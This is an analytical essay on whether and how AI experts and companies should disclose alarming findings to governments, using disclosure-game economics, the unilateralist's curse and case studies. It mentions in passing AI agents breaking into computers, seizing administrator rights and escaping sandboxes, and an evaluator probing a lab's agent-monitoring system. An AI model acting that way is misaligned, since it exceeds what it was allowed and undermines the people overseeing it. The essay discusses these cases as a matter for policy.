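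Officials may also know things the expert doesn't. In recent months researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". An official with both reports could see that two laboratories had made this kind of discovery independently, which a single company's tests could not show. The official could then infer that a third laboratory, perhaps a hostile one, might make it too.

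The cryptography findings also show why officials need time. Organisations are slow to replace vulnerable systems, and each month spent withholding the findings would have left defenders one month less to do it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing their own systems several years from now and have moved the date to the first half of 2027.

For some dangers, a late warning may be useless. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen developments that could stop governments from restraining AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. He considers the growing political influence of AI companies reversible, but the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, even if nobody releases it, because no method exists for proving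 that a developer has deleted every copy. He also thinks that nobody can tell in advance where the points of no return lie. An expert who waits for conclusive evidence may therefore get it only after officials can no longer use it. Barnett wants to keep open the option of halting AI development, which many people reject, but a government that only wants to fix a vulnerability needs early notice too.

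Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and prominent critic of secrecy, used to favour keeping AGI (AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task) secret. He thought openness would cause an intense race, which someone who cut corners on safety might win. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, he says he changed his mind because rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless. He also expects China's government to find out whatever American companies hide from the public, as the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress.

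If Kokotajlo is right, secrecy mainly keeps information from people who could hold the developer to account. This weakens the argument that telling governments could speed up a race, but doesn't refute it. A government may already know that a rival is working on hacking models and still speed up when it learns how well such a model works.

Kokotajlo warns that briefing the president may not count as telling the government. He predicts that the leaders of a secret AGI project would brief the president partly so that the White House would treat any later whistleblower as a traitor. A few officials would then know everything while Congress, the courts and outside scientists knew nothing, so the briefing would only nominally satisfy the argument from legitimate authority.

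### A rule for weighing the two

An expert can compare these arguments with a simple sum. Let h be the chance that the hazard is real, L the harm it would do, and r the share of that harm that a good official response would avert. Let q be the chance that officials overreact, and C the cost if they do. The expert should tell if

h × r × L > q × C

The left side is the average harm prevented by telling the government, and the right side is the average harm caused by overreaction. L and C must be in the same units, and C is net of any harm the overreaction prevents.

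Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that its finding is real (h = 0.1). If it is, the hazard would do 1,000 units of harm, and a good response would avert 30% of that. Telling the government also carries a 20% chance of an overreaction that does 100 units of harm. On average, telling would avert 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 30 units of harm and cause 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the team should tell. These figures are illustrative, as are those in the table, which changes one number at a time.

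| Change to the example | Harm averted | Cost of overreaction | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 20 | Tell |
| q rises to 0.3 | 30 | 30 | Neither |
| q doubles to 0.4 | 30 | 40 | Withhold |
| Staged disclosure halves q to 0.1 | 30 | 10 | Tell |
| h falls to 0.05 | 15 | 20 | Withhold |
| h rises to 0.2 | 60 | 20 | Tell |

Doubling q, the chance of overreaction, from 0.2 to 0.4 reverses the answer, so a reasonable person who trusts officials less can reach the opposite conclusion from the same finding. But distrust is also a reason to look for a safer way of telling them. If staged disclosure brings q back down to 0.2, the team should tell the government.

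A short early notice might give officials less to act on, which would lower r. In the original example, telling everything at once produces a net gain of 10 units. A staged disclosure that halves q is better than that if r stays above 0.2, and better than silence if r stays above 0.1.

If each company applies the rule only to its own evidence, the government may never hear about a hazard that their combined findings would justify reporting. Suppose everyone initially gives a hazard a 1% chance of being real, and a certain test result is five times as likely if it is. A company that sees this result should raise its estimate to about 5%, but it keeps quiet because the break-even point in the example is just under 7%. If a second company independently sees the same result, the two results together justify an estimate of about 20%, which is clearly high enough to tell the government. But the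 second company also keeps quiet, and nobody combines the results. The value of reporting a weak finding therefore depends partly on what evidence officials already have, which the expert can't know.

Technical experts are well placed to estimate h, but the other quantities depend at least partly on politics and economics, and q is probably the hardest to estimate. The Fable 5 order is evidence that q is above zero. The government's response to the cryptography disclosures is more encouraging. On 2 December the National Security Agency called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies, and eight large technology companies backed the call. By 5 December officials had announced no ban on the models whose findings were disclosed.

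The week's events still caused harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes seemingly mixed messages from government and industry that left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was. On the day of the urgent call to upgrade, another official statement said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. The government and the two companies then issued coordinated statements to calm people down. Strictly speaking, officials did not overreact, but an expert who expects this kind of confusion should count its harm on the correct side when weighing the decision.

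The share r can also be very low, because officials may ignore the report or not believe it. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites a policy adviser's account that in June 2025 members of Congress generally did not believe AI companies that explicitly said they were working on superintelligence. Disbelief on that scale is much less likely after the events of 2026. It would make telling the government nearly useless, but it would also make a drastic response less likely, so it is hard to argue for silence on the grounds that officials might either ignore the report or overreact to it.

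### If the finding leaks

The sum so far assumes that a finding stays secret if the expert withholds it. Suppose instead, again for illustration, that there is a 50% chance of a leak. Officials who learn of the danger this way will suspect that the company is hiding more, so the chance of overreaction rises to 40%. The company also loses trust worth 50 units. Assume that a leak still lets officials avert the harm.

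If the finding doesn't leak, silence results in 30 units of harm that officials could have averted. If it leaks, silence results in 0.4 × 100 = 40 units of harm from overreaction plus 50 from lost trust, or 90 in total. The average of the two cases is 60 units. Telling the government still results in 20.

The assumption about averting the harm makes silence look better than it may be, because a leak may come too late for officials to do anything. In that case, the average loss from silence is 75. Leaks also matter to someone who trusts officials very little. If q is 0.4 however officials hear the news, the average loss from telling them is 40, and the average loss from silence is higher than that once the chance of a leak exceeds one in six.

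A 50% chance of a leak is probably too high for an odd result in a sealed test, but it may be too low for an agent that has broken into someone else's computers. Victims and outside researchers uncovered several such break-ins in 2026. Even if nothing leaks, another laboratory can make the same discovery, which has much the same effect. Anthropic and OpenAI defended their cryptography tests partly on this ground, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

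Telling officials also creates a risk of leaks, because more people know about the findings. An expert can reduce that risk by leaving out the technical method, as the two companies did in public. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

### When several teams have the same finding

The rule treats the expert as the only person deciding. Often several teams could tell the government, and then the outcome depends on the team most inclined to do so. Suppose five teams have the same finding, and each independently has a 20% chance of disclosing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

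If disclosure would be a mistake, there is a high chance that at least one team will make it, even though each team is cautious. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It is related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the value of the prize.

In their model, N agents each estimate the value of some action to the common good and act if the estimate is positive. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If p is the chance that one agent wrongly judges a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one agent takes it is

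P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, a single agent then makes the mistake about 16% of the time, and a group of four about 50%.

The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling, and cite the United Nations Security Council veto as an example. Inside a company, a finding may have to pass from an engineer to a manager, a lawyer, a policy team and an executive before it reaches an official. If each of the five has a 20% chance of stopping it, it has a 67% chance of never arriving. In 1945, Szilárd and other scientists petitioned President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the bomb, but Saunders recounts that the petition never got through the chain of command.

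The two versions of the curse call for opposite corrections. If any of five companies could tell officials on its own, each should worry that it is the one overestimating the benefits of doing so, but when five people in one company must all agree before it tells them, each should worry about being the one who is too pessimistic.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy:

- **Share evidence and reasoning.** Teams that compare notes may find that one of them has made an error. But sharing takes time, and teams may not know who else has the finding. Where the danger lies in spreading the information, sharing may itself be the disclosure they are arguing about.
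- **Discount your own estimate.** A team should ask what the action would be worth if every other team had decided against it. With normally distributed values and errors, both with a standard deviation of 1, two agents should act only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four only when it exceeds 1. Few people can do such a calculation about a real political decision, and they would usually have to guess how many other teams there are.
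- **Let someone else decide.** The teams can follow a law or an existing institution, or hold a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the pause held until a conference the next year produced guidelines. But an institution may be biased, and following national laws can just move the problem up a level, to the most enthusiastic government.

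A vote among the teams able to act leaves out everyone who chose not to develop that ability because they thought it was a bad idea. It also leaves out the public, who may bear most of the harm.

A well-known objection to deferring to the group is the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions in Vietnam. Most of his colleagues with access presumably thought leaking would do more harm than good, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that a wider vote might have supported him. They concede that if a group already has a strong bias against acting alone, more deference makes things worse.

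AI companies probably have such a bias, since careers, shares and confidentiality agreements discourage employees from speaking to outsiders. The curse is therefore a weaker argument for silence than the 67% suggests. It is strongest against publishing a dangerous method, because one person who publishes overrides everyone who chose not to. A confidential report to an official with authority over the problem is closer to the third remedy, as long as that official can keep it confidential and consult others.

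### Whose decision is it?

Saunders's argument from legitimate authority leads to an objection to the whole rule. Voters choose officials to decide how much risk the country should accept and what it should pay to reduce that risk. An expert who withholds a finding because q × C looks too large makes that decision for the officials, who cannot correct the expert's numbers because they don't know there was anything to decide.

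The estimates are also easy to skew. An expert who imagines a 1% chance that the news leads to a war causing 10,000 units of harm can add 100 units to the case for silence, outweighing everything else in the example. Self-interest can also skew the estimates toward silence, even if nobody is dishonest. A company might suffer all the harm from an overreaction but only a tenth of the harm from the hazard. For the company, telling the government then prevents 3 units of harm and causes 20, although it prevents 30 for the public.

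Distrust of officials can also help keep them incompetent. When California was considering SB 1047, Senator Wiener's first bill on frontier models, Anthropic successfully lobbied to remove a proposed Frontier Model Division, warning that its opinions or political agenda might lead it to harm developers. Saunders conceded that the division might have worked badly, but replied that it would only have advised the Attorney General and that a company worried about its design should have proposed a better one. Officials without expert staff or early reports are more likely to overreact when a crisis reaches them.

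There should be a strong presumption that someone in government is told about an alarming finding, so an expert's decision should mainly be about how to tell them. But no official's authority is unlimited, and an expert may have specific evidence that the people who would receive a finding intend to use it to attack civilians or seize power. Telling those people would not give the public control over the decision. Even then, the evidence is a reason to avoid those particular recipients, and a legislature, a court or another agency may still be safe to tell.

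Telling none of them requires a much larger margin than the simple rule does. Saunders suggests that anyone who imposes a serious risk on others should show benefits perhaps ten times as large as the harms, to allow for errors in the calculation. Withholding information about a real danger imposes such a risk. By that standard, the expected harm from overreaction in the worked example would have to reach 300 units to justify silence. With q at 0.2, an overreaction would have to cause 1,500 units of harm, which is more than the hazard would cause.

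## What officials can learn from a softened report or from silence

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that officials believe every report and learn nothing from silence. But a sensible official who knows that experts fear an overreaction will suspect that a "minor problem" is larger than reported, and may wonder why a company has been quiet for a year.

Economists have studied how much such an official can work out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of their models into two types. In one, the official can verify the expert's evidence, so the expert can withhold it but cannot lie. In the other, nobody can check what the expert says. An AI finding usually contains both kinds of information. An official can confirm from the logs that an agent seized administrator rights, but has to take the expert's word for how worrying that is.

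### When nobody can check the report

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of unverifiable advice. An expert who knows the facts sends a message to an official, who then chooses a response that affects them both.

Suppose a finding's severity is a number from 0 to 1, and the official initially considers every value equally likely. The official wants the response to equal the severity. The expert always wants it 0.05 lower, and the official knows this. For a finding of 0.6, the expert wants a response of 0.55. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the actual response and the one they want.

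Officials cannot rely on exact reports in this setting. If the official believed every number, an expert with a finding of 0.6 would report 0.55. An official who expected this would add 0.05 to each report, so the expert would subtract 0.10, and so on. Vague categories work better because an expert who can say only "mild", "serious" or "extreme" cannot understate a finding by just 0.05. Understating it by a whole category would usually bring a weaker response than even the expert wants.

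The boundaries between the categories follow from two conditions. The official responds to each category with its midpoint, which is the average severity in it. And an expert whose finding lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two responses, or experts with findings nearby would switch category. If one category runs from s to t and the next from t to u, the expert at t wants t − 0.05, which must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

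t − 0.05 = ½ × [(s + t)/2 + (t + u)/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

u − t = (t − s) − 0.2

Each category is therefore 0.2 shorter than the milder one below it. Three categories have lengths L, L − 0.2 and L − 0.4, which must add up to 1, so L is 0.533. With four categories, L would be 0.55 and the last would have length −0.05, which is impossible, so the official can believe at most three different messages.

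| Message | Severities covered | Share of findings | Official's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Mild" | 0 to 0.533 | 53% | 0.267 |
| "Serious" | 0.533 to 0.867 | 33% | 0.7 |
| "Extreme" | 0.867 to 1 | 13% | 0.933 |

The official learns least from "mild", which covers more than half of all findings. Experts are tempted to use the word for somewhat worse findings too, but they don't because the response would drop too far, from 0.7 to 0.267. The drop is that large only because the category is so wide. An expert who says "extreme" is asking for a stronger response than experts usually want, so the official can take the word almost literally.

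An expert gains little by softening reports to an official who expects it. The official's responses still average 0.5, as they would if the expert reported every number honestly, but they are less accurate. A finding of 0.55 gets a response of 0.7, which is an overreaction, and a finding of 0.5 gets 0.267, which is closer to neglect. The official's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 0.13, compared with 0.29 with no advice and zero with full honesty. The expert would also do better under full honesty, because the response would always be 0.05 from the one the expert wants, rather than typically 0.14. But the expert cannot prove that a particular report is honest.

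As the gap in aims grows, the official can believe fewer distinct messages. Three are credible only if the gap is below 1/12 (about 0.083), and two only if it is below 1/4. Jain and Roy (2026) derive these limits in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* for an expert who wants a stronger response than the decision maker, and the same limits apply in reverse to an expert who wants a weaker one. With a gap of 0.1, "mild" covers everything up to 0.7.

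Communication stops once the gap reaches 0.25. An official who has learned nothing responds with 0.5. Suppose an expert has the worst possible finding, with a severity of 1, and reporting it would lead to a response of 1. With a gap of 0.25, the expert wants a response of 0.75, which is halfway between 0.5 and 1, so the expert gains nothing by raising the alarm. If the gap is larger or the finding is less severe, the expert prefers the uninformed response. The official has no reason to listen, since no finding would lead the expert to raise the alarm.

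These numbers are upper limits. Jain and Roy note that another stable outcome always exists, in which the official ignores every message and so the expert has no reason to say anything meaningful. Both sides prefer the outcome with more messages, but a government and a company that distrust each other may not reach it.

The gap can also change with the news. In Jain and Roy's example, a regional manager wants to expand more than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. A good public forecast therefore makes her reports on local conditions less credible. An alarming AI incident could have a similar effect if it makes officials want drastic action and leaves companies' preferences unchanged. The companies' reassurances would then be less credible just when officials most needed to know whether they were true.

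Officials can improve the advice they get by limiting their response in advance. In the example, the official could promise to do whatever the expert recommends, but never less than 0.05. The expert could then recommend the response they wanted for all but the mildest findings and would have no reason to disguise the severity. The official's typical error would fall from 0.13 to about 0.05. The promise is hard to keep because an official who learns that a finding is severe will want to do more than the expert recommends. A statute would make the promise more believable, which is an argument for the kind of fixed process Anthropic asked for after the export-control order in June.

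### When silence is bad news

Suppose a company can prove how severe its finding is by handing over the logs, and the official knows the finding exists. The company wants the mildest possible response. The apparent advantage of staying silent disappears in steps, a process economists call unraveling. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets out the argument as it applies to firms with favourable news.

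If severity is uniform from 0 to 1, an official might first assume that a silent company has an average finding, 0.5. Every company with a milder finding would then disclose it. The remaining silent companies would have findings between 0.5 and 1, so the official's estimate would rise to 0.75, and companies with findings below 0.75 would disclose too. The estimate would then rise to 0.875, and the process would continue until only a company with the worst possible finding had nothing to gain by disclosing it. The official should therefore assume the worst about any company that stays silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of this result in 1981, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) recounts.

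The argument fails if the company may have nothing to report. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the firm earns. He answered that investors do not know whether a silent manager has any information. A manager with bad news can pass for one with no news, because a manager with no news cannot prove it.

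Suppose each company has a finding with probability p, and the average hazard is the same whether or not anyone has found it. The official cannot tell which companies have findings. A company with a finding reports it if the severity is below some threshold t and hides it otherwise. At the threshold, the company must be indifferent between reporting and silence, so t must equal the official's estimate of the severity when a company is silent. That estimate is an average over two groups:

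- Companies with no finding make up a share 1 − p of the total and have an average severity of 1/2.
- Companies hiding a finding make up a share p(1 − t) and have an average severity of (1 + t)/2.

Setting the weighted average equal to t gives

t = [(1 − p)/2 + p(1 − t²)/2] / [1 − pt]

which simplifies to pt² − 2t + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is

t = (1 − √(1 − p)) / p

| Chance that a company has a finding (p) | Threshold, and official's estimate after silence (t) | Share of findings hidden | Share of silent companies hiding something |
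| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 49% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 24% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 9% | 90% |

The hidden findings are always the worst ones. When few companies test their models, an official learns almost nothing from silence, and companies hide nearly half of their findings. When almost every company tests, silence becomes suspicious and most companies report. If p, the share of companies that test, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the number of reports per 100 companies rises from about 29 to 68, while the number of hidden findings barely changes, from 21 to 22.

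Real officials may not be this suspicious. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player could disclose private information to another. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many recipients weren't sceptical enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback, and the players who withheld information had, on average, predicted this correctly. A company that expects officials to treat silence as innocent will likewise hide more than the table suggests.

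Researchers tested a simple remedy in related experiments, according to VoxEU. They told receivers what fraction of senders had reported and what fraction had stayed silent at each level of quality. The receivers' guesses improved and the senders disclosed more, though not everything. An official cannot know how severe unreported findings are, but could at least publish how many companies run a given test and how many have ever reported a result from it.

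A company may also stay silent because it cannot predict what officials want. CLS Blue Sky Blog gives this as a reason unraveling may stop. An official who receives the finding might ban the model or ignore the problem, while one who hears nothing is likely to carry on as before. A company that dislikes uncertainty can prefer silence even if the average response to its report would be reasonable. Even if the export-control order was an exception, it gave companies a reason to stay silent because it widened the range of responses they had to consider.

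### Inspectors inside laboratories

An inspector can make silence more informative, without revealing any findings, by confirming that a company ran a test and read the results. This raises p, so if the company then reports nothing, the official has more reason to suspect that it is hiding something. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) shows more generally that, if the disclosure threshold stays the same, silence is more likely to mean concealment when the sender is more likely to have information.

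*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. METR ran the earliest such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. So inspectors can also produce findings themselves, and a company cannot later claim that those findings do not exist.

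The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessments, and Anthropic's has committed to an ongoing arrangement. How much officials learn will depend partly on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. Charnock and colleagues list options ranging from nothing, to a bare statement that a review took place, to a detailed report. In Dye's model, even the bare statement has some value, but not much if nobody knows what the evaluators examined.

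They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive material, and the evaluator would say whether any redaction affected the conclusions. Without that statement, an official would have to guess whether each redaction hid a trade secret or a failure.

What an evaluator examines matters as much as whether the findings are published. If an evaluator examines the monitoring of agents but never sees the sandboxes, officials can infer more from silence about monitoring, but silence about sandboxes remains as ambiguous as before. A company could exploit this by inviting inspectors only where it expects them to find nothing. Charnock and colleagues would limit this by having the company grant every information request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to the evaluator. They also list unannounced assessments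 as an option.

### Why a duty to report can discourage testing

Requiring companies to report whatever they find may not make their silence easier to interpret. Companies decide how much to look for, and a duty to report can discourage them from looking.

In the model of silence, suppose a company cares only about keeping the official's response low, and half of all companies are known to have findings. A company that has not tested stays silent and faces a response of 0.59. If it tests, it can report any finding milder than 0.59 and hide the rest, which lowers the response by 0.17 on average. It will pay up to that much for the test.

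Now suppose an enforceable law requires companies to report all findings. Silence then means that the company has not tested, so the official responds with 0.5. A company that tests must report the result, and the response again averages 0.5. The company gains nothing from the test, so it will not pay for one, and the law could leave officials with no information. A company that also fears officials would overreact to a severe finding has a further reason not to test.

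Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reach a more moderate conclusion in a fuller model, where firms sell products to consumers and can pay to learn how dangerous those products are. Requiring firms to disclose what they already know benefits consumers. But firms acquire more information when they may stay silent about bad results, so more good news reaches consumers. Either rule can be better, depending on which effect is larger.

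That trade-off looks different for AI findings. In Polinsky and Shavell's argument, voluntary disclosure helps because consumers hear more good news, but officials mostly need the bad news, which a company would still hide. However, in their basic model, a firm cannot make its product safer after a test. An AI company that discovers a weak sandbox can repair it, so the test has some public value even if officials never hear about it. Companies also test because customers want reliable products and engineers want to fix them, which limits how much testing a reporting duty would prevent.

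Liability may affect the choice too. Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules are equivalent if firms must compensate consumers for all harm, because consumers then have no reason to care about the risk. This finding hardly applies to a catastrophe, since no company could pay for all the damage.

The earlier *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) concluded that sellers who may stay silent have too much incentive to acquire information, so a duty to disclose is desirable for them. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that this result depends on buyers and sellers starting out equally informed. Owners often know more about an asset than buyers do, even before investigating it, and in that case mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome. AI researchers are often in that position. An engineer who has noticed strange traffic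 on a server can guess what a full investigation would find, and under a strict reporting duty the company has a reason not to start one.

Officials can also learn something from a company's decision not to investigate. Polinsky and Shavell observe that if firms have some prior idea of their risks, consumers should treat such a decision as a sign of above-average danger. This inference restores some of the incentive to test, provided officials can see which companies chose not to.

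Minimum testing rules address the problem more directly. If a company must run a test anyway, it cannot choose to stay ignorant of a bad result, and a duty to report the result no longer discourages the test. Polinsky and Shavell say that mandatory disclosure would clearly be desirable if a government could perfectly regulate how firms acquire information. In practice, regulators know too little, and their rules cover only part of the risk. American bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but they don't have to test them for a heavier rider or test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

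An AI testing rule would have similar gaps. Officials could require hacking tests and specify how strong the sandbox must be, but before July few would have thought to require a search for improvised message boards. A company that complied would also have less reason to run unusual tests that might reveal something unexpected. Minimum rules can therefore ensure that companies run familiar tests, but less familiar ones still depend on inspectors and the company's own curiosity.

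A reporting duty is weakest when it depends on an assessment that the company designs itself. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies required to report only what a risk assessment reveals have an incentive to skip the assessment, or do it less rigorously, if no rule sets minimum requirements for it. California's duty to summarise assessments of internal use has this weakness.

### What happened to countries that reported outbreaks

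Governments face the same choice when they detect a dangerous disease. On 24 November 2021, South Africa told the World Health Organization about a new variant of the coronavirus, soon named Omicron. The next day Britain announced a halt to flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries. From 29 November the United States barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in any of eight countries in the region. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill in genetic sequencing.

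The complaint had some merit. Dutch health authorities soon found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. The bans targeted the region whose scientists had looked hardest for new variants, which gave other countries a reason to look less. Defenders of the bans could reply that Omicron was spreading fastest in southern Africa and that even a few days' delay might help hospitals prepare. But even a ban that protects the country imposing it can make the next outbreak harder to detect.

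South African scientists kept reporting despite the bans, and in April 2022 they drew attention to two more Omicron lineages, BA.4 and BA.5. They had professional reasons to publish and a reputation to maintain. Other countries may have responded differently to the bans, and any outbreak that a government successfully hid would be missing from the comparison.

The economists Anup Malani and Ramanan Laxminarayan modelled this decision in 2011. In their model, a country with imperfect information about an outbreak can report it to get medical help, but risks losing trade. They found that restricting trade with countries suspected of having undetected outbreaks encourages reporting, because a country that stays silent then risks losing trade too, and reporting adds less to its losses. They also found that better detection does not necessarily lead to more reports, because a report based on a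 more reliable test costs the country more trade.

Their result suggests that officials who want AI companies to report should compare how they treat companies that report with how they treat companies that stay silent. A strict response to a reported escape discourages reporting less if officials also inspect silent companies with similar systems. June's export-control order put no such pressure on silent companies because it applied only to Anthropic's models.

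Malani and Laxminarayan also stress informal sources, such as press reports, which make outbreaks public without relying on the government concerned. Under international rules adopted in 2005, the World Health Organization can use such reports and ask the country to verify them. A rumour likewise makes it harder for a company to hide what it knows. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) extends Dye's model to managers who face outside news that may be false, and finds that such news affects how easily they can pretend to know nothing.

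### AI incidents in companies' securities filings

Companies listed on American stock exchanges already must tell investors about important risks, and two 2026 studies checked whether their filings mention real AI incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from a public database and matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies. They searched the annual, quarterly and special reports that each company filed in the following 12 months.

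The filings identified only 4 of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%. For three more, the company disclosed a related lawsuit or other legal consequence. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and the language matched both in just 84 of these. Chincholikar and Chawla found nothing related for the remaining 22. To check their search, they read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents with no specific disclosure and found no specific disclosures they had missed.

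Money and legal trouble seem to explain most of the exceptions, which include Zillow, which reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors' robotaxi unit Cruise, at about $478 million. Chincholikar and Chawla could not detect a link between disclosure and the severity of the harm, but with only seven disclosed cases, their test could have detected only a very large difference.

The 4 in 307 figure does not measure illegal concealment. Companies need to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's cruel answer may have no meaningful effect on the finances of a company as large as Alphabet. Companies may also have discussed incidents in press releases or on their websites, which the study did not search. Every incident was already public, since the database relies mainly on news coverage. The study therefore shows that a duty to inform investors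 does not produce a record of AI incidents, but not how many incidents companies kept secret.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, found much the same in a larger sample, drawn partly from the same database. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. In half of the incidents, the company disclosed the type of risk involved neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Few individuals can sue over such harms, so they rarely cost the company anything.

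Disclosure of AI risks has grown quickly. Company filings omitted the relevant type of risk for 68% of AI incidents in 2022, compared with 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies seldom changed their wording because of an incident. Where they had already disclosed the risk, 45% of the relevant passages stayed unchanged afterwards and another 44% changed without adding anything about that risk.

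General warnings of this kind resemble the "mild" message in Crawford and Sobel's model. Companies with very different records can all print the same sentence, so readers learn little from it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an example from cybersecurity, where companies' warnings once helped predict later breaches. That link weakened after 2011 guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission led companies to disclose cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. A duty to report specific facts can be more effective. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

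Neither study covers most frontier developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded in the period studied. Allmendinger and colleagues note that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

### Repeated dealings, reputation and several experts

The models describe one expert advising one official once. Frontier developers will deal with the same agencies many times, so an official can reward candour or stop trusting a company that misled them. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies repeated advice with the same preferences as in the severity example. When both sides care enough about the future, the expert can tell the truth and the official responds with a compromise closer to the official's own preference than to the expert's. A government could therefore get honest reports by responding slightly less harshly than it would like.

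This works only if both sides expect the relationship to last. An official who may leave after the next election has less to lose by overreacting, and a researcher may make only one alarming finding in a career. The company will be around longer than either of them, but an extreme finding can still tempt it to sacrifice its reputation.

A reputation for candor can also help a company hide bad findings. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) adapts Dye's model to managers who withhold bad news only some of the time. Suppose p is 0.9 and the official thinks there is an even chance that a company always reports its findings. If the company stays silent, the official estimates the severity at 0.70, compared with 0.76 if the company were certain to hide bad news. A company that only appears candid can therefore hide the worst 30% of its findings, up from 24%. Officials should value a good record but still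 check the companies that have one.

An official who hears from several experts can compare their reports. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021) describes two experts who see the same evidence and report at the same time. If their reports differ, the official knows something is wrong and can respond in a way that hurts them both, so neither gains by lying alone. An agency could apply this by questioning a developer and an outside evaluator separately about the same incident. The check fails if the two sources agree on a story beforehand, and companies in one industry that all fear the same regulation have a reason to do so.

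In these models, the official also knows whether the expert tends to exaggerate or soften findings. In reality, an expert who fears that officials will ignore a finding may exaggerate it, while one who fears that they will overreact may soften it, and both may call it "serious". An official who doesn't know which reaction the expert fears can't tell whether to treat the finding as more or less serious than reported.

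## How estimates were shaped to suit or to steer policy

In the economists' models, the expert's preferences are fixed and the official tries to allow for them when judging the expert's advice. In intelligence agencies, what leaders want also affects what analysts write. Some analysts have made estimates less alarming to suit leaders who needed good news, and others have done so because they feared that leaders would widen a war.

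### How close analysts should be to policymakers

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s and 1960s, wrote in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949) that analysts must be close enough to policymakers to know which questions matter, but not so close that they lose their objectivity. He thought being too far away was the greater danger, though people often remember him as an advocate of distance.

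Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence on the most important questions is usually ambiguous and fixing one kind of failure tends to cause another. An agency that missed an attack can start warning more readily, but it will then raise more false alarms, and leaders will learn to ignore it. Betts also blamed leaders who disregard warnings more than analysts who miss them. Warner writes in *Politicization and Advantage* (2019) that Betts thinks analysts should present their assessments in ways that engage policymakers' concerns, as long as policy preferences never determine the judgement.

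That line is hard to maintain because much of the distortion happens in the packaging. Paul Pillar, a CIA officer for 28 years, explains why in *The Perils of Politicization* (2010), which describes two forms of politicization. Leaders can mislead the public by using intelligence selectively, or their preferences can influence the analysts' own judgements. Direct orders to change a judgement are rare and often fail, since analysts know they are improper and resent them. Usually the influence comes from analysts knowing what leaders want to hear.

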